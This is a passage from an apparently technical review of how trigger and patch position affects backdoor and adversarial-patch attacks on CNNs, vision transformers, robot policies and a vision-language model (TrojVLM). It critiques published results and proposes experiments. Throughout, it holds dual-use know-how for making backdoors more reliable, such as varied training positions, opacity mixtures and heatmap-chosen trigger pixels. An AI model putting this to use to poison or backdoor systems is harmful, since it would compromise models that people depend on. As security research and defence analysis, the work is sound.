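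Some patches work at several positions but work much better at some than at others. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, optimised one patch over ten tasks, always placing it on the table beneath an object the robot had to move. Across five robot models, placing the patch by the task object lowered the success rate by 24.5 to 44.5 percentage points more than placing it at the most effective of three table positions chosen without regard to the objects. Moving the patch to a different object also changed which object the robot failed to handle.

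These gains are much larger than any that attention maps gave for faint changes, but the comparison favours placing the patch under the object because Liu and colleagues optimised it there, not at the other table positions. The robots' second camera, on the wrist, may also contribute to the effect. A patch under the target object is likely to be in its view as the gripper approaches, while a patch elsewhere on the table may not be. Hiding the object can't explain the result, because the object stands on top of the patch and stays visible.

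None of these experiments measures how much placement adds once a patch's content has been trained over random positions. Lu and colleagues trained their patch this way but didn't systematically vary its position at test time. Liu and colleagues varied the test position, but their training placed the patch only beneath objects. Testing Lu and colleagues' patch at positions chosen by attention, beside the task object and at random would measure this. For image classifiers, Fendley and colleagues found that placing patches trained over random positions at the most salient position added 1 to 8 points over a random one. The gain could be larger for robots, because a patch has to stay in view while the arm and the wrist camera move.

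## How position affects a trained-in trigger

The position of a backdoor trigger in the poisoned training images may affect how well the model learns to respond to it. Position can also matter at test time, because the model may not respond if the attacker places the trigger somewhere else. An adversarial patch has a position only at test time, since the attacker does not add it to the training images.

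A(p, q) is the targeted ASR when the trigger is at position p in training and position q in testing. Comparing A(p, p) across values of p shows how position affects learning. Comparing A(p, q) across values of q, with p fixed, shows the effect of moving a trigger the model has already learned.

### The position in training

Abad and colleagues varied the training position together with the trigger's size, colour and poison ratio. They used four CNNs (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) and three datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). The trigger was a black, white or green square in one of the four corners or in the middle. Its width was 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width, so the largest square covered 0.64% of the area. The poison ratio ranged from 0.5% to 2%. They ran each combination five times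 and count 11,120 backdoored models, including a few hundred with other kinds of trigger.

The best position depended on the dataset:

| Dataset | Triggers narrower than 8% | Triggers of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | corners about equal, middle worse | little difference between positions |
| TinyImageNet | middle much better, corners mostly near 0% | middle better, corners at most about 40% |

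On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ASR of small triggers in the middle was around 10% for every model except AlexNet. A model with no backdoor would have about the same ASR if a tenth of the test images already belonged to the target class, so these models had hardly learned the trigger. AlexNet, by contrast, reached a high ASR on CIFAR-10 only with the trigger in the middle. The best position can therefore differ between models as well as datasets.

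Abad and colleagues suggest that TinyImageNet differs because its objects are less often centred. This could explain why a trigger in the middle does no worse on that dataset, but not why triggers in the corners fail. Image size may also matter. They enlarged the MNIST images to 64 pixels, the CIFAR-10 images to 128 and the TinyImageNet images to 224. ResNet-152 reduces these to final grids of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and 7 by 7 cells, then averages the cells. A trigger that affects only the corner cell changes one of the 4 cells averaged for MNIST, but only one of 49 for TinyImageNet.

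Size and colour could outweigh position. In one condition, widening a black square in the bottom right corner from 6% to 8% raised ResNet-152's ASR from 40% to more than 90%. In the corners of MNIST images, where the background is black, black squares did badly but white squares did well. Gu and colleagues had put bright pixels in the same kind of corner, and their backdoor worked almost every time.

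Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020) tested real objects as triggers for face recognition in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and clip-on earrings. They then retrained the last layers of networks already trained on faces to recognise the ten people, with a poison ratio of 25%. On VGG16, six of the objects had an attack success rate (ASR) between 98% and 100%, but the earrings reached only 69%. On ResNet-50, the earrings reached 58%, while the others scored at least 95%. DenseNet fits this pattern less well, because the earrings' ASR of 85% was higher than the 81% for white tape, but clean accuracy fell to 63%.

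Earrings differ from sunglasses in more than position, so Wenger and colleagues ran two further tests. They digitally moved the earrings to different distances and angles from the centre of the face and trained three new models for each location. The ASR fell as the earrings moved away from the centre. They also compared three objects on and off the face, using VGG16:

| Object | ASR on the face | ASR off the face | Clean accuracy on the face | Clean accuracy off the face |
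|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 99% | 69% | 100% | 91% |
| Bandana | 98% | 72% | 100% | 93% |
| Sunglasses | 99% | 81% | 100% | 90% |

When placed on the face, the earrings worked as well as the other objects, so their poor result came mainly from their usual location. Wenger and colleagues' conclusion that triggers off the face fail whatever they look like is too strong, since an ASR of 69% to 81% is still far above the 10% they measured for models without a backdoor.

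The loss of clean accuracy is probably connected to the lower ASR. If a model barely detects a trigger, the poisoned photographs, a quarter of the training set, are effectively ordinary faces with the wrong names. Wenger and colleagues found that a backdoored model relied mainly on the face whether or not the person wore earrings. Their training procedure may have added to the effect, because it shifted images by up to 10% of their width or height, which could push a trigger near the edge out of the picture.

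In both studies, most of each network stayed as it was before the poisoning. The models therefore had to rely on features they already had and could not develop new early filters for the trigger, whereas the digit network of Gu and colleagues had developed such filters. Abad and colleagues found that AlexNet barely learned the backdoor until they retrained more of its layers. Training a whole network on the poisoned data might make more positions usable, but neither study measured this.

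Position made almost no difference in a vision-language model. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes TrojVLM, an attack that makes a model insert a chosen text into its captions or answers when the image contains a trigger. For the location test, the trigger was a square of 20 by 20 pixels, which covers less than 0.8% of the image. Lyu trained only the part of BLIP-2 that connects the image encoder to the language model. The table shows how often the chosen text appeared, in percent:

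| Trigger location | Image captions | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| Upper right | 99.0 | 97.6 |
| Bottom left | 99.6 | 99.2 |
| Bottom right | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Centre | 98.4 | 98.0 |
| Random for each image | 98.1 | 94.5 |

Lyu concludes that the attack is robust to the trigger's location. But with success rates this high, even a good position could add little. Testing positions with a smaller trigger would be more informative, because there would be more room for differences between them. In the upper left corner, a 5 by 5 pixel square succeeded on 66.4% of captions and 60.2% of answers. The location test also doesn't show whether a model trained with the trigger in one corner would respond to it in another.

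### Moving the trigger at test time

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) observed that most backdoor experiments used the same trigger position in training and testing. They trained two CNNs, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, with a 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The ASR was 100% at this position but fell below 50% when they moved the square by two or three pixels at test time.

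They then tried changes that could move a trigger without anyone knowing where it was. One was to mirror the whole image from left to right. Another was to shrink the image by a few pixels and add a black border of random width on each side. They tested both on ordinary backdoored models and on models for which they had randomly mirrored and shrunk the poisoned images during training. The table shows the ASR in percent:

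| Test image | VGG-19, ordinary | VGG-19, varied training | ResNet-34, ordinary | ResNet-34, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mirrored | 1.1 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Shrunk by 2 pixels | 22.7 | 100.0 | 14.9 | 100.0 |
| Shrunk by 4 pixels | 1.6 | 100.0 | 1.5 | 100.0 |

These changes also alter what the trigger looks like, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of position. It does show that a CNN can learn a trigger that still works when moved, if the poisoned images included the same kind of variation.

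For their location test, Li and colleagues randomly cropped the clean images before adding the trigger, so it always covered the same pixels. A data supplier, however, has to add the trigger before handing over the images. If the victim then randomly crops or mirrors them, as is common in training, the trigger would move with them, and the victim would unintentionally make the backdoor less sensitive to position.

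The face recognition experiments fit this explanation. Wenger and colleagues used photographs in which each object naturally sat a little differently on every face, and also randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored the training images. Six of the seven objects still reached at least 98% on VGG16, a CNN like the models Li and colleagues attacked.

### Measuring every position

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, compared CNNs with vision transformers by testing a learned trigger across the image. Their measure is the average of A(p, q) over all test positions q:

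average ASR = (1/n) Σ A(p, q),

where n is the number of positions. They tried both pasting the trigger and adding it to the original pixels as a faint pattern.

Their small CNN had three convolutional layers followed by two layers with separate weights for every input. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with a 3 by 3 pixel trigger, either in the top left corner or in the centre. Moving the trigger one pixel at a time gives 30 × 30 = 900 positions. The average ASR was about 10% for both training positions and both ways of inserting the trigger, which is about chance level for ten classes. The trigger worked only where it appeared in the poisoned images, and shifting it by a few pixels broke the attack.

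They repeated the test on ResNet-18 with ImageNet photographs and a trigger pasted in the top left corner. In the area they mapped around that corner, the average was 5.04% for a 3×3-pixel trigger and 7.52% for a 9×9-pixel trigger. The attack again worked only close to the training position.

Vision transformers gave a very different result. Liu and colleagues took a ViT that was already trained, fine-tuned it on poisoned ImageNet photographs, and moved the trigger over the model's 196 image squares. The trigger filled exactly one square. In the table, strength is the Euclidean size of the change to the image:

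| Training position | Type of trigger | Strength | Average ASR over 196 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | pasted | 20 | 99.30% |
| Centre | added | 0.5 | 67.01% |
| Centre | added | 1 | 79.76% |
| Centre | added | 4 | 98.89% |
| Two opposite corners | added | 1 | 68.82% |

A stronger trigger worked at more positions. Training at two positions also helped, as long as neither was in a corner. For each poisoned image, Liu and colleagues put the trigger at one of two squares on the diagonal, such as those in the fourth row and column and the thirteenth row and column. Over three such pairs, the average ASR was roughly 90%, which was 10.37% higher than with training at the centre alone. They also compared the pair of corners with the centre, but a single corner would be a better baseline for measuring what the second position adds.

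Triggers trained at the centre were weakest in the four corners. The corners are only 4 of 196 squares, so even if a trigger never worked there, its average could still reach 98%. Weak corners alone therefore can't explain an average as low as 79.76%. The pasted trigger averaged 99.30%, so it still succeeded on at least about two thirds of images in the corners.

After training with the trigger in the top left corner, an added trigger worked well only in that corner's row and column. This may be because the ViT's position embeddings are similar for squares in the same row or column.

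### How much the architecture explains

Liu and colleagues attribute the contrast to architecture, because attention connects all parts of an image while a CNN's filters are local. But those filters produce much the same features wherever the trigger sits. The small CNN's sensitivity could instead come from its last two layers, which have separate weights for each location. That explanation doesn't work for ResNet-18, which averages its final grid. But a trigger in the corner always has the image border beside it, and ResNet-18 may have learned the trigger and border together.

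The movements weren't comparable either. Liu and colleagues moved the trigger one pixel at a time in the CNNs, but by whole squares of 16 pixels in the ViT. A pasted trigger that fills one square therefore gives the ViT the same content at each position, and only the place code changes. A smaller step would split the trigger between neighbouring squares. An average over all pixel positions could be much lower than 99.30%, but they report only whole-square steps for the ViT.

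Their later comparison of attacks is stronger evidence against an explanation based on architecture alone. It includes BadNets, the simple pasted trigger of Gu and colleagues, and two attacks designed for vision transformers, DBIA and BadViT, which optimise the trigger to draw the model's attention. All the models in this comparison were ViTs. With the trigger at its training position, each of the four attacks in the table had an ASR of at least 97.7% on every dataset. Averaged over positions, the rates in percent were very different:

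| Attack | ImageNet, 10 classes | ImageNet, all classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 14.27 | 1.17 | 14.54 | 11.24 |
| DBIA | 13.51 | 2.33 | 34.12 | 51.27 |
| BadViT | 100.00 | 99.83 | 100.00 | 99.84 |
| PASTA | 98.87 | 97.70 | 99.97 | 99.99 |

On the ten-class version of ImageNet, BadNets had an ASR of 99.80% with the trigger in its trained position, but an average of 14.27% across positions, not far above chance. On the full dataset, the average was 1.17%, which is what it would be if the trigger worked at only slightly more than two of the 196 squares. Attention between all squares was clearly not enough to make this trigger work away from its trained position.

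The large change that BadViT's trigger makes to the image can't fully explain its success, although Liu and colleagues give that as the reason. On the ten-class dataset, they measured almost the same change for BadViT (42.05) as for BadNets (42.15), yet BadViT's trigger worked everywhere and BadNets' trigger worked almost nowhere except its original position. DBIA changes the image more than either, partly because its trigger covers nine squares, but it averaged only 13.51%.

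The pasted trigger in Liu and colleagues' first experiment is an even closer match for BadNets. Both replace one square with a fixed pattern, and both results are for a ViT on ImageNet. The pasted trigger had a strength of 20 and averaged 99.30%, while BadNets had a strength of 39 and averaged 1.17%. If both strengths are on the same scale, the weaker trigger was far less sensitive to position. The training position may explain this, since triggers trained in corners transferred poorly to other positions in the first experiment, but different patterns or fine-tuning settings could also be responsible. Training the same pattern at the centre and in a corner, with identical settings, would show how much of the gap comes from training position.

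PASTA's own attack is meant to work with the trigger at any square. It trains with the trigger at nine positions: the centre of the image, the centre of each quarter and the four corners. It chooses the four corners combined only as often as any one of the other five positions, because training at the corners helps less. The attack also alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the model, so its averages of 97.70% to 99.99% can't be credited to the nine positions alone.

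Varied training made triggers less sensitive to position in Li and colleagues' CNNs, and training at two central positions did so to a lesser degree in ViTs. The CNN tests covered only mirrored images and small shifts, so they don't show that a CNN trigger can work everywhere in an image. A fair comparison of the architectures would use the same range of training positions for both and move the trigger by the same distances.

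### Mismatches in strength

A trigger can also differ between training and testing in its size or opacity. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a stronger trigger usually worked on models trained with a weak one, but a weaker trigger often failed on models trained with a strong one. Li and colleagues had seen the same asymmetry in 2020, when darkening the grey part of their trigger lowered the ASR but brightening it did not.

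Training with a mixture of trigger opacities made the backdoor much more tolerant of changes in opacity at test time. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Lin and colleagues measured each model's ASR at the test opacity where it was lowest. The best model trained with a single opacity reached 10.61%, while a model trained with a mixture of full and 10% opacity reached 92.77%.

Position has no such direction, because moving a trigger doesn't make it stronger or weaker. But mismatches in position and strength might interact. In the ViT experiments, Liu and colleagues used the same trigger strength in training and testing, and stronger triggers tolerated more movement. An attacker who trains with a faint trigger could try using a stronger one at test time to make up for an inexact position. Measuring A(p, q) again with the trigger strengthened only in the test images would show whether this works.

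## Choosing a backdoor trigger's position with a heatmap

An attacker choosing a trigger's position before training has only a clean model from which to compute the heatmap. The trigger will act on a different model, because training on the poisoned images changes the weights. The attacker wants the position p with the highest A(p, p), the targeted ASR of a trigger trained and tested at p. Each value of A(p, p) comes from a separately trained model, while the heatmap scores all positions with the same clean model.

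The heatmap can be badly wrong about where a trigger will work. The digit trigger of Gu and colleagues worked almost every time in a dark corner of the image, and there is no reason to expect a heatmap to favour that corner.

### When a clean model's map can help

The simplest case is a network in which training changes only the last step, the weighted sum that turns features into class scores. Write φ(x) for the features that the frozen layers compute from an image x, and x′ for the same image with the trigger at position p. The trigger's average effect on the features is

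d(p) = average of φ(x′) − φ(x).

Suppose training on the poisoned images adds c·d(p) to the target class's weights w, where c is a positive number. The trigger then raises the target score by an average of

w·d(p) + c‖d(p)‖².

The term w·d(p) is the trigger's effect on the clean model, where it works like an adversarial patch, and c‖d(p)‖² is the effect that training adds. This is only a rough model, because real training also adjusts the other classes' weights and the trained model has to keep classifying clean images correctly.

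Both terms depend on position only through d(p), which the attacker can compute without retraining. A trigger is easy to train at a given position if it shifts the features far in the same direction on every image. If it shifts a feature by +1 on half of the images and −1 on the other half, the average shift is zero and the last layer has no consistent shift to learn.

A trigger has a more consistent effect in a plain corner of a photograph than in the middle, where it hides something different in each image. This may be one reason Abad and colleagues found that small triggers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 did worse in the middle. Grad-CAM shows where an image already contains evidence for a class, so it doesn't measure how consistent a trigger's effect is across images.

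Retraining the whole network also changes φ, which makes the clean model's d(p) less relevant. A clean model's map should therefore predict best when the attack changes the model little, as with few poisoned images or short training.

### Pixels chosen from target-class images

In 2022, Gong, Chen and colleagues, in *ATTEQ-NN*, described an attack by a model supplier who chooses the trigger's pixels with an attention map. The procedure has four steps:

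1. The attacker trains a second network for the same task. It is a residual attention network, a CNN that learns to weight its own features.
2. The attacker runs this network on clean images of the target class and gets one map per image.
3. The attacker averages the maps and keeps the single map closest to the average.
4. The highest-scoring pixels become the trigger's mask. To match a square trigger l pixels wide, the attacker takes the top l² pixels. Every image gets the same mask.

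The attacker then optimises the values of these pixels to activate a chosen unit in the clean model, and retrains the model on clean and poisoned images.

The map is the output of the last module of the residual attention network, and computing it requires no gradient. Each module computes features T and weights S, and outputs (1 + S)·T, so a pixel with strong features can score highly even if its weight S is zero. For images 32 pixels wide, the map has only 8 by 8 cells before the attacker enlarges it.

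One choice in this procedure that is open to question is taking the map from a different network than the one under attack. Gong and colleagues justify this by arguing that good classifiers tend to focus on the same features, such as a deer's antlers. But Nishankar and colleagues found that each heatmap method's accuracy in locating the object varied a lot between models, so a map from one network may be a poor guide to another.

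The map shows where the important features are in target-class images, but the trigger has to work on images of other classes. If the target is "deer", the mask covers where antlers usually appear, and a photograph of a truck may have nothing important there. When most objects are near the middle, the averaged map may also be little more than a central blob. A square in the centre of the image would have been a natural control.

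### What the attention map adds

Gong and colleagues compared the attention mask with a solid square in the bottom right corner, optimising the trigger's content in both cases. The table shows the targeted ASR in percent, with the corner square before the arrow and the attention mask after it. VGG-Flower-l contains small photographs of ten kinds of flower, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs.

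| Dataset | 1 by 1 pixel | 2 by 2 | 3 by 3 | 4 by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Flower-l | 18.5 → 29.0 | 32.0 → 42.0 | 48.5 → 74.5 | 51.0 → 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 44.9 → 55.6 | 58.3 → 95.6 | 91.0 → 97.7 | 95.6 → 98.1 |
| GTSRB | 78.7 → 87.7 | 75.0 → 97.0 | 93.5 → 94.7 | 91.7 → 93.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5 → 95.4 | 97.3 → 99.6 | 99.4 → 99.8 | 99.2 → 99.3 |

The attention mask did better in every condition. On two sets of larger images, 224 pixels wide, it gained between 9 and 35 percentage points.

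On CIFAR-10, the gain from choosing the position with a heatmap fell from 37 points for a 2 by 2 pixel trigger to 2.5 for a 4 by 4 one. On VGG-Flower-l, it rose from 10.5 points for a single pixel to 47 for the largest trigger. Gong and colleagues write that the gain shrinks as the trigger grows because a larger corner square is more likely to cover important pixels, which doesn't fit the VGG-Flower-l result. A simpler explanation is that position can't add much when the corner square already succeeds more than 90% of the time, as on CIFAR-100.

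The two triggers differ in shape as well as position. The corner trigger is a solid square, while the attention mask may consist of scattered pixels, which can affect more of a CNN's filter positions. With 3 by 3 filters, a 4 by 4 square changes the inputs of 25 filter positions if it is in the corner and 36 if it is away from the border. Sixteen isolated pixels could change the inputs of up to 144. The real number for the mask is likely to be lower, because the selected pixels come from an enlarged 8 by 8 map and so probably clump together.

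Gong and colleagues state that a connected trigger would still be effective but give no figures. Testing a solid square at the map's highest point and the attention mask's exact pattern moved to the corner would separate the effect of the trigger's shape from that of its position.

The corner square is also a weak baseline. The same work tests RobNet, an earlier attack that optimises its trigger on the clean model as well but puts it at several locations without using a heatmap. The table compares the three at the default trigger sizes and poison ratios, with the ASR in percent:

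| Dataset | Trigger size | Corner square | RobNet | Attention mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Flower-l | 4 by 4 | 51.0 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| VGG-Flower-h | 8 by 8 | 46.5 | 58.5 | 69.0 |
| ImageNette | 8 by 8 | 79.1 | 82.0 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 by 4 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 by 2 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| GTSRB | 3 by 3 | 93.5 | 99.5 | 94.7 |

The 47-point gain on VGG-Flower-l shrinks to 8.5 points against RobNet, and the attention mask does about 5 points worse than RobNet on traffic signs. RobNet and the corner square have identical success rates and clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so these may be the same runs. RobNet differs from the attention attack in more than position, but its results show that an attacker can reach most of these success rates without a heatmap.

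Optimising the trigger and the model alternately often helped as much as the attention mask. For a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, the mask raised the attack success rate by 11 points, and alternating optimisation raised it by another 26. The attacker computes the mask only once, before retraining the model.

The gains on CIFAR-10 seem to conflict with the results of Abad and colleagues, who found that small triggers worked better in the corners than in the middle. If the attention mask does lie near the middle, the triggers' content could explain the difference. Abad and colleagues used plain black, white and green squares, while Gong and colleagues optimised each trigger to activate the clean model. An optimised trigger can benefit from w·d(p), the effect it already has before any poisoning. Testing each trigger at each position on the clean model would measure this effect.

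The attack's full version did especially well at low poison ratios, where a clean model's map should be most informative. With 0.3% of the retraining images poisoned, it reached 90.9% on traffic signs, compared with 26.8% for RobNet. The cause of this advantage is unclear because the full version also alternates between trigger and model, and there is no comparison of the two masks at different poison ratios.

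### Extending the method to vision transformers

Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to vision transformers. They still took the map from the residual attention network, which is a CNN, although a ViT has attention weights of its own. Their ablation again compares the attention mask with a square in the bottom right corner. The table also gives the clean accuracy of each backdoored model and of a ViT without a backdoor, all in percent:

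| Dataset | ASR, corner | ASR, attention | Clean accuracy, corner | Clean accuracy, attention | Clean accuracy, no backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.47 | 92.82 | 74.66 | 80.39 | 89.82 |
| GTSRB | 12.96 | 76.25 | 53.19 | 73.72 | 95.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.75 | 99.92 | 48.60 | 53.09 | 75.75 |
| ImageNette | 79.84 | 88.87 | 83.10 | 84.15 | 89.63 |
| VGG-Flower-h | 67.50 | 75.50 | 94.00 | 94.50 | 95.50 |

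The very large gains on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB are hard to trust because training the models for the corner trigger seems to have gone wrong. On GTSRB, the corner model's clean accuracy was 42 points below that of a model without a backdoor. Poisoned images lower clean accuracy when the model can't detect the trigger, but a poison ratio of 5%, the default for GTSRB, is unlikely to lower it by 42 points. The attention mask's gains of 8 to 9 points on ImageNette and VGG-Flower-h are easier to trust because the clean accuracies of the two models differ by about one point or less.

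The table leaves out VGG-Flower-l because its row is probably a copying error. All six ASR and clean accuracy figures for the first three versions of the attack on a ViT are identical to those that the 2022 work reports for a CNN with triggers of one, four and nine pixels. The clean accuracy of the full attack on CIFAR-10 also differs between two tables. It is 98.77% in one and 89.82% in the other, and the lower figure is the same as that of the model without a backdoor. These problems make the ViT ablation much weaker evidence than the earlier ablation on CNNs.

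Gong and colleagues also compare their attack with TrojViT, which ranks a vision transformer's image squares by salience to determine where the trigger goes. TrojViT plants its backdoor by changing bits of the model's weights in memory, and is designed to change as few as possible. The backdoored model therefore stays close to the clean one, so the clean model's ranking should be most reliable in this case.

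The two attacks were about equally successful in this comparison. With triggers of 16 by 16 pixels, the ASR across six datasets ranged from 94.9% to 99.1% for TrojViT and from 95.1% to 99.9% for the attack of Gong and colleagues. Both attacks have several other components, so the figures don't show how much the ranking contributes. Testing TrojViT with a randomly chosen square would measure that directly.

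### A trigger for frozen layers

*Let's Focus* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2024) studies a case in which most of the model stays fixed. A server trains a CNN on public images and sends it to several clients. The clients freeze the convolutional layers, train the last layers on their own images, and send their updates to the server, which averages them. In the main experiments, three of the ten clients are attackers.

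Ordinary triggers did badly here. A fixed square had an ASR of 17.6% on CIFAR-10 and between 5.4% and 11.6% on three other datasets. Arazzi and Nocera argue that the frozen layers discard any feature they haven't learned. That can't be true of all triggers, because Wenger and colleagues also retrained only the last layers of their networks, and their sunglasses and bandanas still worked almost every time. Those objects were much larger, and the poison ratio was 25%.

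The attack uses Grad-CAM to decide where to put the trigger in each image. The trigger covers every pixel whose heatmap value exceeds a threshold, so its position, size and shape vary from image to image. The attacker then optimises the covered pixels until the altered images produce nearly the same weight gradients as real images of the target class. The frozen layers should therefore respond to the trigger as they would to the target class.

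To test how much the heatmap contributes, Arazzi and Nocera used the same method to optimise a square trigger in a fixed corner. They also tested this corner trigger with the image's main features hidden under random noise. The table gives the ASR in percent and the two gains in percentage points. CINIC-10 contains small photographs, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Corner trigger | Corner trigger, main features hidden | Trigger in the Grad-CAM region | Gain from hiding | Remaining gain |
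|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.3 | 40.0 | 91.1 | 7.7 | 51.1 |
| CINIC-10 | 22.3 | 26.7 | 73.3 | 4.4 | 46.6 |
| SVHN | 7.8 | 23.4 | 72.1 | 15.6 | 48.7 |
| GTSRB | 18.9 | 33.3 | 86.5 | 14.4 | 53.2 |

Hiding the main features helped on all four datasets but accounted for only 9% to 24% of the total gain. The rest came from replacing the corner square with a trigger that fills the Grad-CAM region.

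This remaining gain may not come entirely from position, because the trigger's size and shape changed too. Size matters in this attack, since the ASR fell when a higher threshold shrank the covered region. Arazzi and Nocera attribute this partly to the lack of room for the target's features. They also report results at the best of five thresholds for each dataset, which favours the Grad-CAM version. A fairer comparison would use a corner trigger with the same area and outline as the Grad-CAM region.

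The attack may also depend less on poisoning than its description suggests. The server averages the clients' updates, so one attacker among 100 clients should have little influence. Yet in that setting the ASR stayed above 60% on all four datasets, and it was at most 5 points lower than with one attacker among ten.

Arazzi and Nocera take this result as a sign of robustness, but the trigger may work largely as an adversarial patch. If it makes the frozen layers respond as they do to the target class, last layers trained without poisoning might predict that class anyway. Poisoning did make a clear difference on GTSRB, where the ASR rose to nearly 100% when half of the clients were attackers. Testing the same trigger on a model trained only by honest clients would show whether poisoning also matters on the other datasets.

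If much of the trigger's effect occurs without poisoning, it is less surprising that a clean model's heatmap helps, because the heatmap would then mostly be predicting how the clean model responds, as it does for an adversarial patch.

### Sensitivity within a transformer's squares

Attention and Grad-CAM maps describe particular images. Deng and Zhou (2024), in *One Pixel is All I Need*, looked for positions where a vision transformer is sensitive regardless of the image. They computed the input gradient for each of 1,000 photographs, summed the gradients, and did the same for 1,000 images of random noise.

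Across many publicly available ViTs, pixels near the centre of each 16 by 16 square in the resulting map had larger values than pixels at the square's edges. With photographs, squares near the border of the image also had more influence than those in the middle, although the main object is often in the middle.

The way a ViT reads its input explains why the pattern repeats. The model multiplies the pixels of every square by the same weights. Write w_i for the weights that belong to pixel i within a square, and g_j for the gradient of the output with respect to the list of numbers that represents square j. The gradient at that pixel is

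w_i · g_j.

The weights w_i are the same in every square, while g_j depends on the image and on the square's position in it. If the model has learned larger weights for central pixels, the centre of every square will tend to be more sensitive than the rest of it.

This doesn't explain why the central weights are larger. Deng and Zhou trained ViTs from scratch on ImageNet and found that the pattern developed gradually with a standard training method. They could also train ViTs with different patterns, so the architecture doesn't require this one. The Swin Transformer's map instead peaked at one place in the image.

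The shared weights are also a reason to expect the map to stay useful after poisoning. Deng and Zhou trained most of their backdoored models for only one epoch, a single pass through the training images. If that changes the first layer's weights only slightly, the backdoored model should keep much the same pattern within each square.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a white 4 by 4 pixel trigger and a poison ratio of 10%. They trained models with the trigger at different positions along the diagonal of a square, from corner to corner. The trigger always stayed within one square, so splitting it between two squares can't explain any difference in the results.

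Deng and Zhou report in their main text that they ran the experiment ten times with different squares, and that triggers at the centre always did better than triggers at the edge. In the appendix, they say only that the centre "typically" does better, and they recommend repeating the experiment to see the pattern clearly because the training results are unstable. It is therefore plausible that central triggers work better, but uncertain by how much.

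They also don't say whether they kept the signs when they added the gradients. Keeping the signs would suit a trigger with fixed content better than taking absolute values.

The main attack uses a single pixel as the trigger. The pixel's position varies from image to image during training, and at test time it is placed at the centre of a square. On ImageNet, the attack success rate (ASR) was 98.69% with a poison ratio of 10% and 87.31% with 0.2%. In one variant, the trigger appeared only in the corners of squares during training, and the ASR with the trigger at the centre was still 94.14%.

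These rates don't show how much the centre position contributed, because Deng and Zhou don't compare them with the same models' rates for a pixel at the edge. Training at varied positions could by itself explain much of the success, as it did for Li and colleagues' moved triggers.

Someone with full access to the model can also try one pixel after another. Deng and Zhou tried the most sensitive positions on their map, then the pixels with the largest gradients for that image, and adjusted the pixel's brightness each time. This worked on every test image, typically within 1,000 trials. They cite an earlier one-pixel attack without a backdoor that changed the model's answer on only 16.04% of ImageNet images, so the poisoning probably makes a large difference. But they never tried the pixels in random order, and up to 1,000 trials per image might have been enough without the map.

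### Comparing a heatmap with retrained models

The missing evidence is a measured position map for triggers. Adversarial patches have one in PatchMap, but a patch needs only one ordinary run of the model per position. A trigger needs a newly trained model. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Compute the heatmap S(p) from the clean model.
2. Choose a coarse grid, such as 7 by 7 positions, and train several backdoored models for each position with the same square trigger and poison ratio.
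3. Measure A(p, p) for every position, and also B(p), the rate at which the same trigger produces the target class on the clean model.
4. Compare the ranking of positions by S(p) with the rankings by A(p, p), by B(p), and by the difference A(p, p) − B(p).

The difference A(p, p) − B(p) is the part of the ASR that poisoning adds. A heatmap that predicts only B(p) would help with placing adversarial patches but would not show where a model learns a trigger most easily. As in a fair test for patches, the trigger should be weak enough to succeed on about half of the images at a typical position.

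Each position's distance from the centre of the image should serve as a baseline, since a heatmap that predicts no better than this distance adds nothing.

With five models per position, the 7 by 7 grid requires 245 trained models for each dataset and architecture. That is a lot for a single attack paper, though Abad and colleagues trained far more to compare trigger settings. The experiment is quite feasible on small images such as those in CIFAR-10. It would be most informative to run it both with frozen early layers and with the whole network retrained, because the clean model's map should predict much better when the early layers are frozen.

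## Finding and covering a trigger with a heatmap

An attacker uses a heatmap to predict where a trigger would work, while a defender uses one to find a trigger already in the image. The defender's task is easier in one respect, because their heatmap comes from the model that learned the trigger rather than a clean one. But each heatmap describes a single image, so it can show a trigger only if that image contains one. A customer checking a newly delivered model usually has only clean images, so most heatmap defences run at test time, on each image the model receives.

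### Heatmaps that move to the trigger

In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in a CNN that recognises 14 diseases in chest X-rays, using a small black square in the centre of the image as the trigger. On an X-ray without the trigger, the Grad-CAM map was highest over the lungs. Adding the trigger shifted the map towards the breastbone, where the square was. A map from a middle layer located the trigger more precisely, although both maps had the same number of cells. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that earlier layers are better at detecting simple features such as a few black pixels.

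The paper shows maps for only one X-ray, so it gives no detection rate. A radiologist would also have to notice that the map looks wrong. If the trigger lay where signs of the disease usually appear, a map centred on it would look normal.

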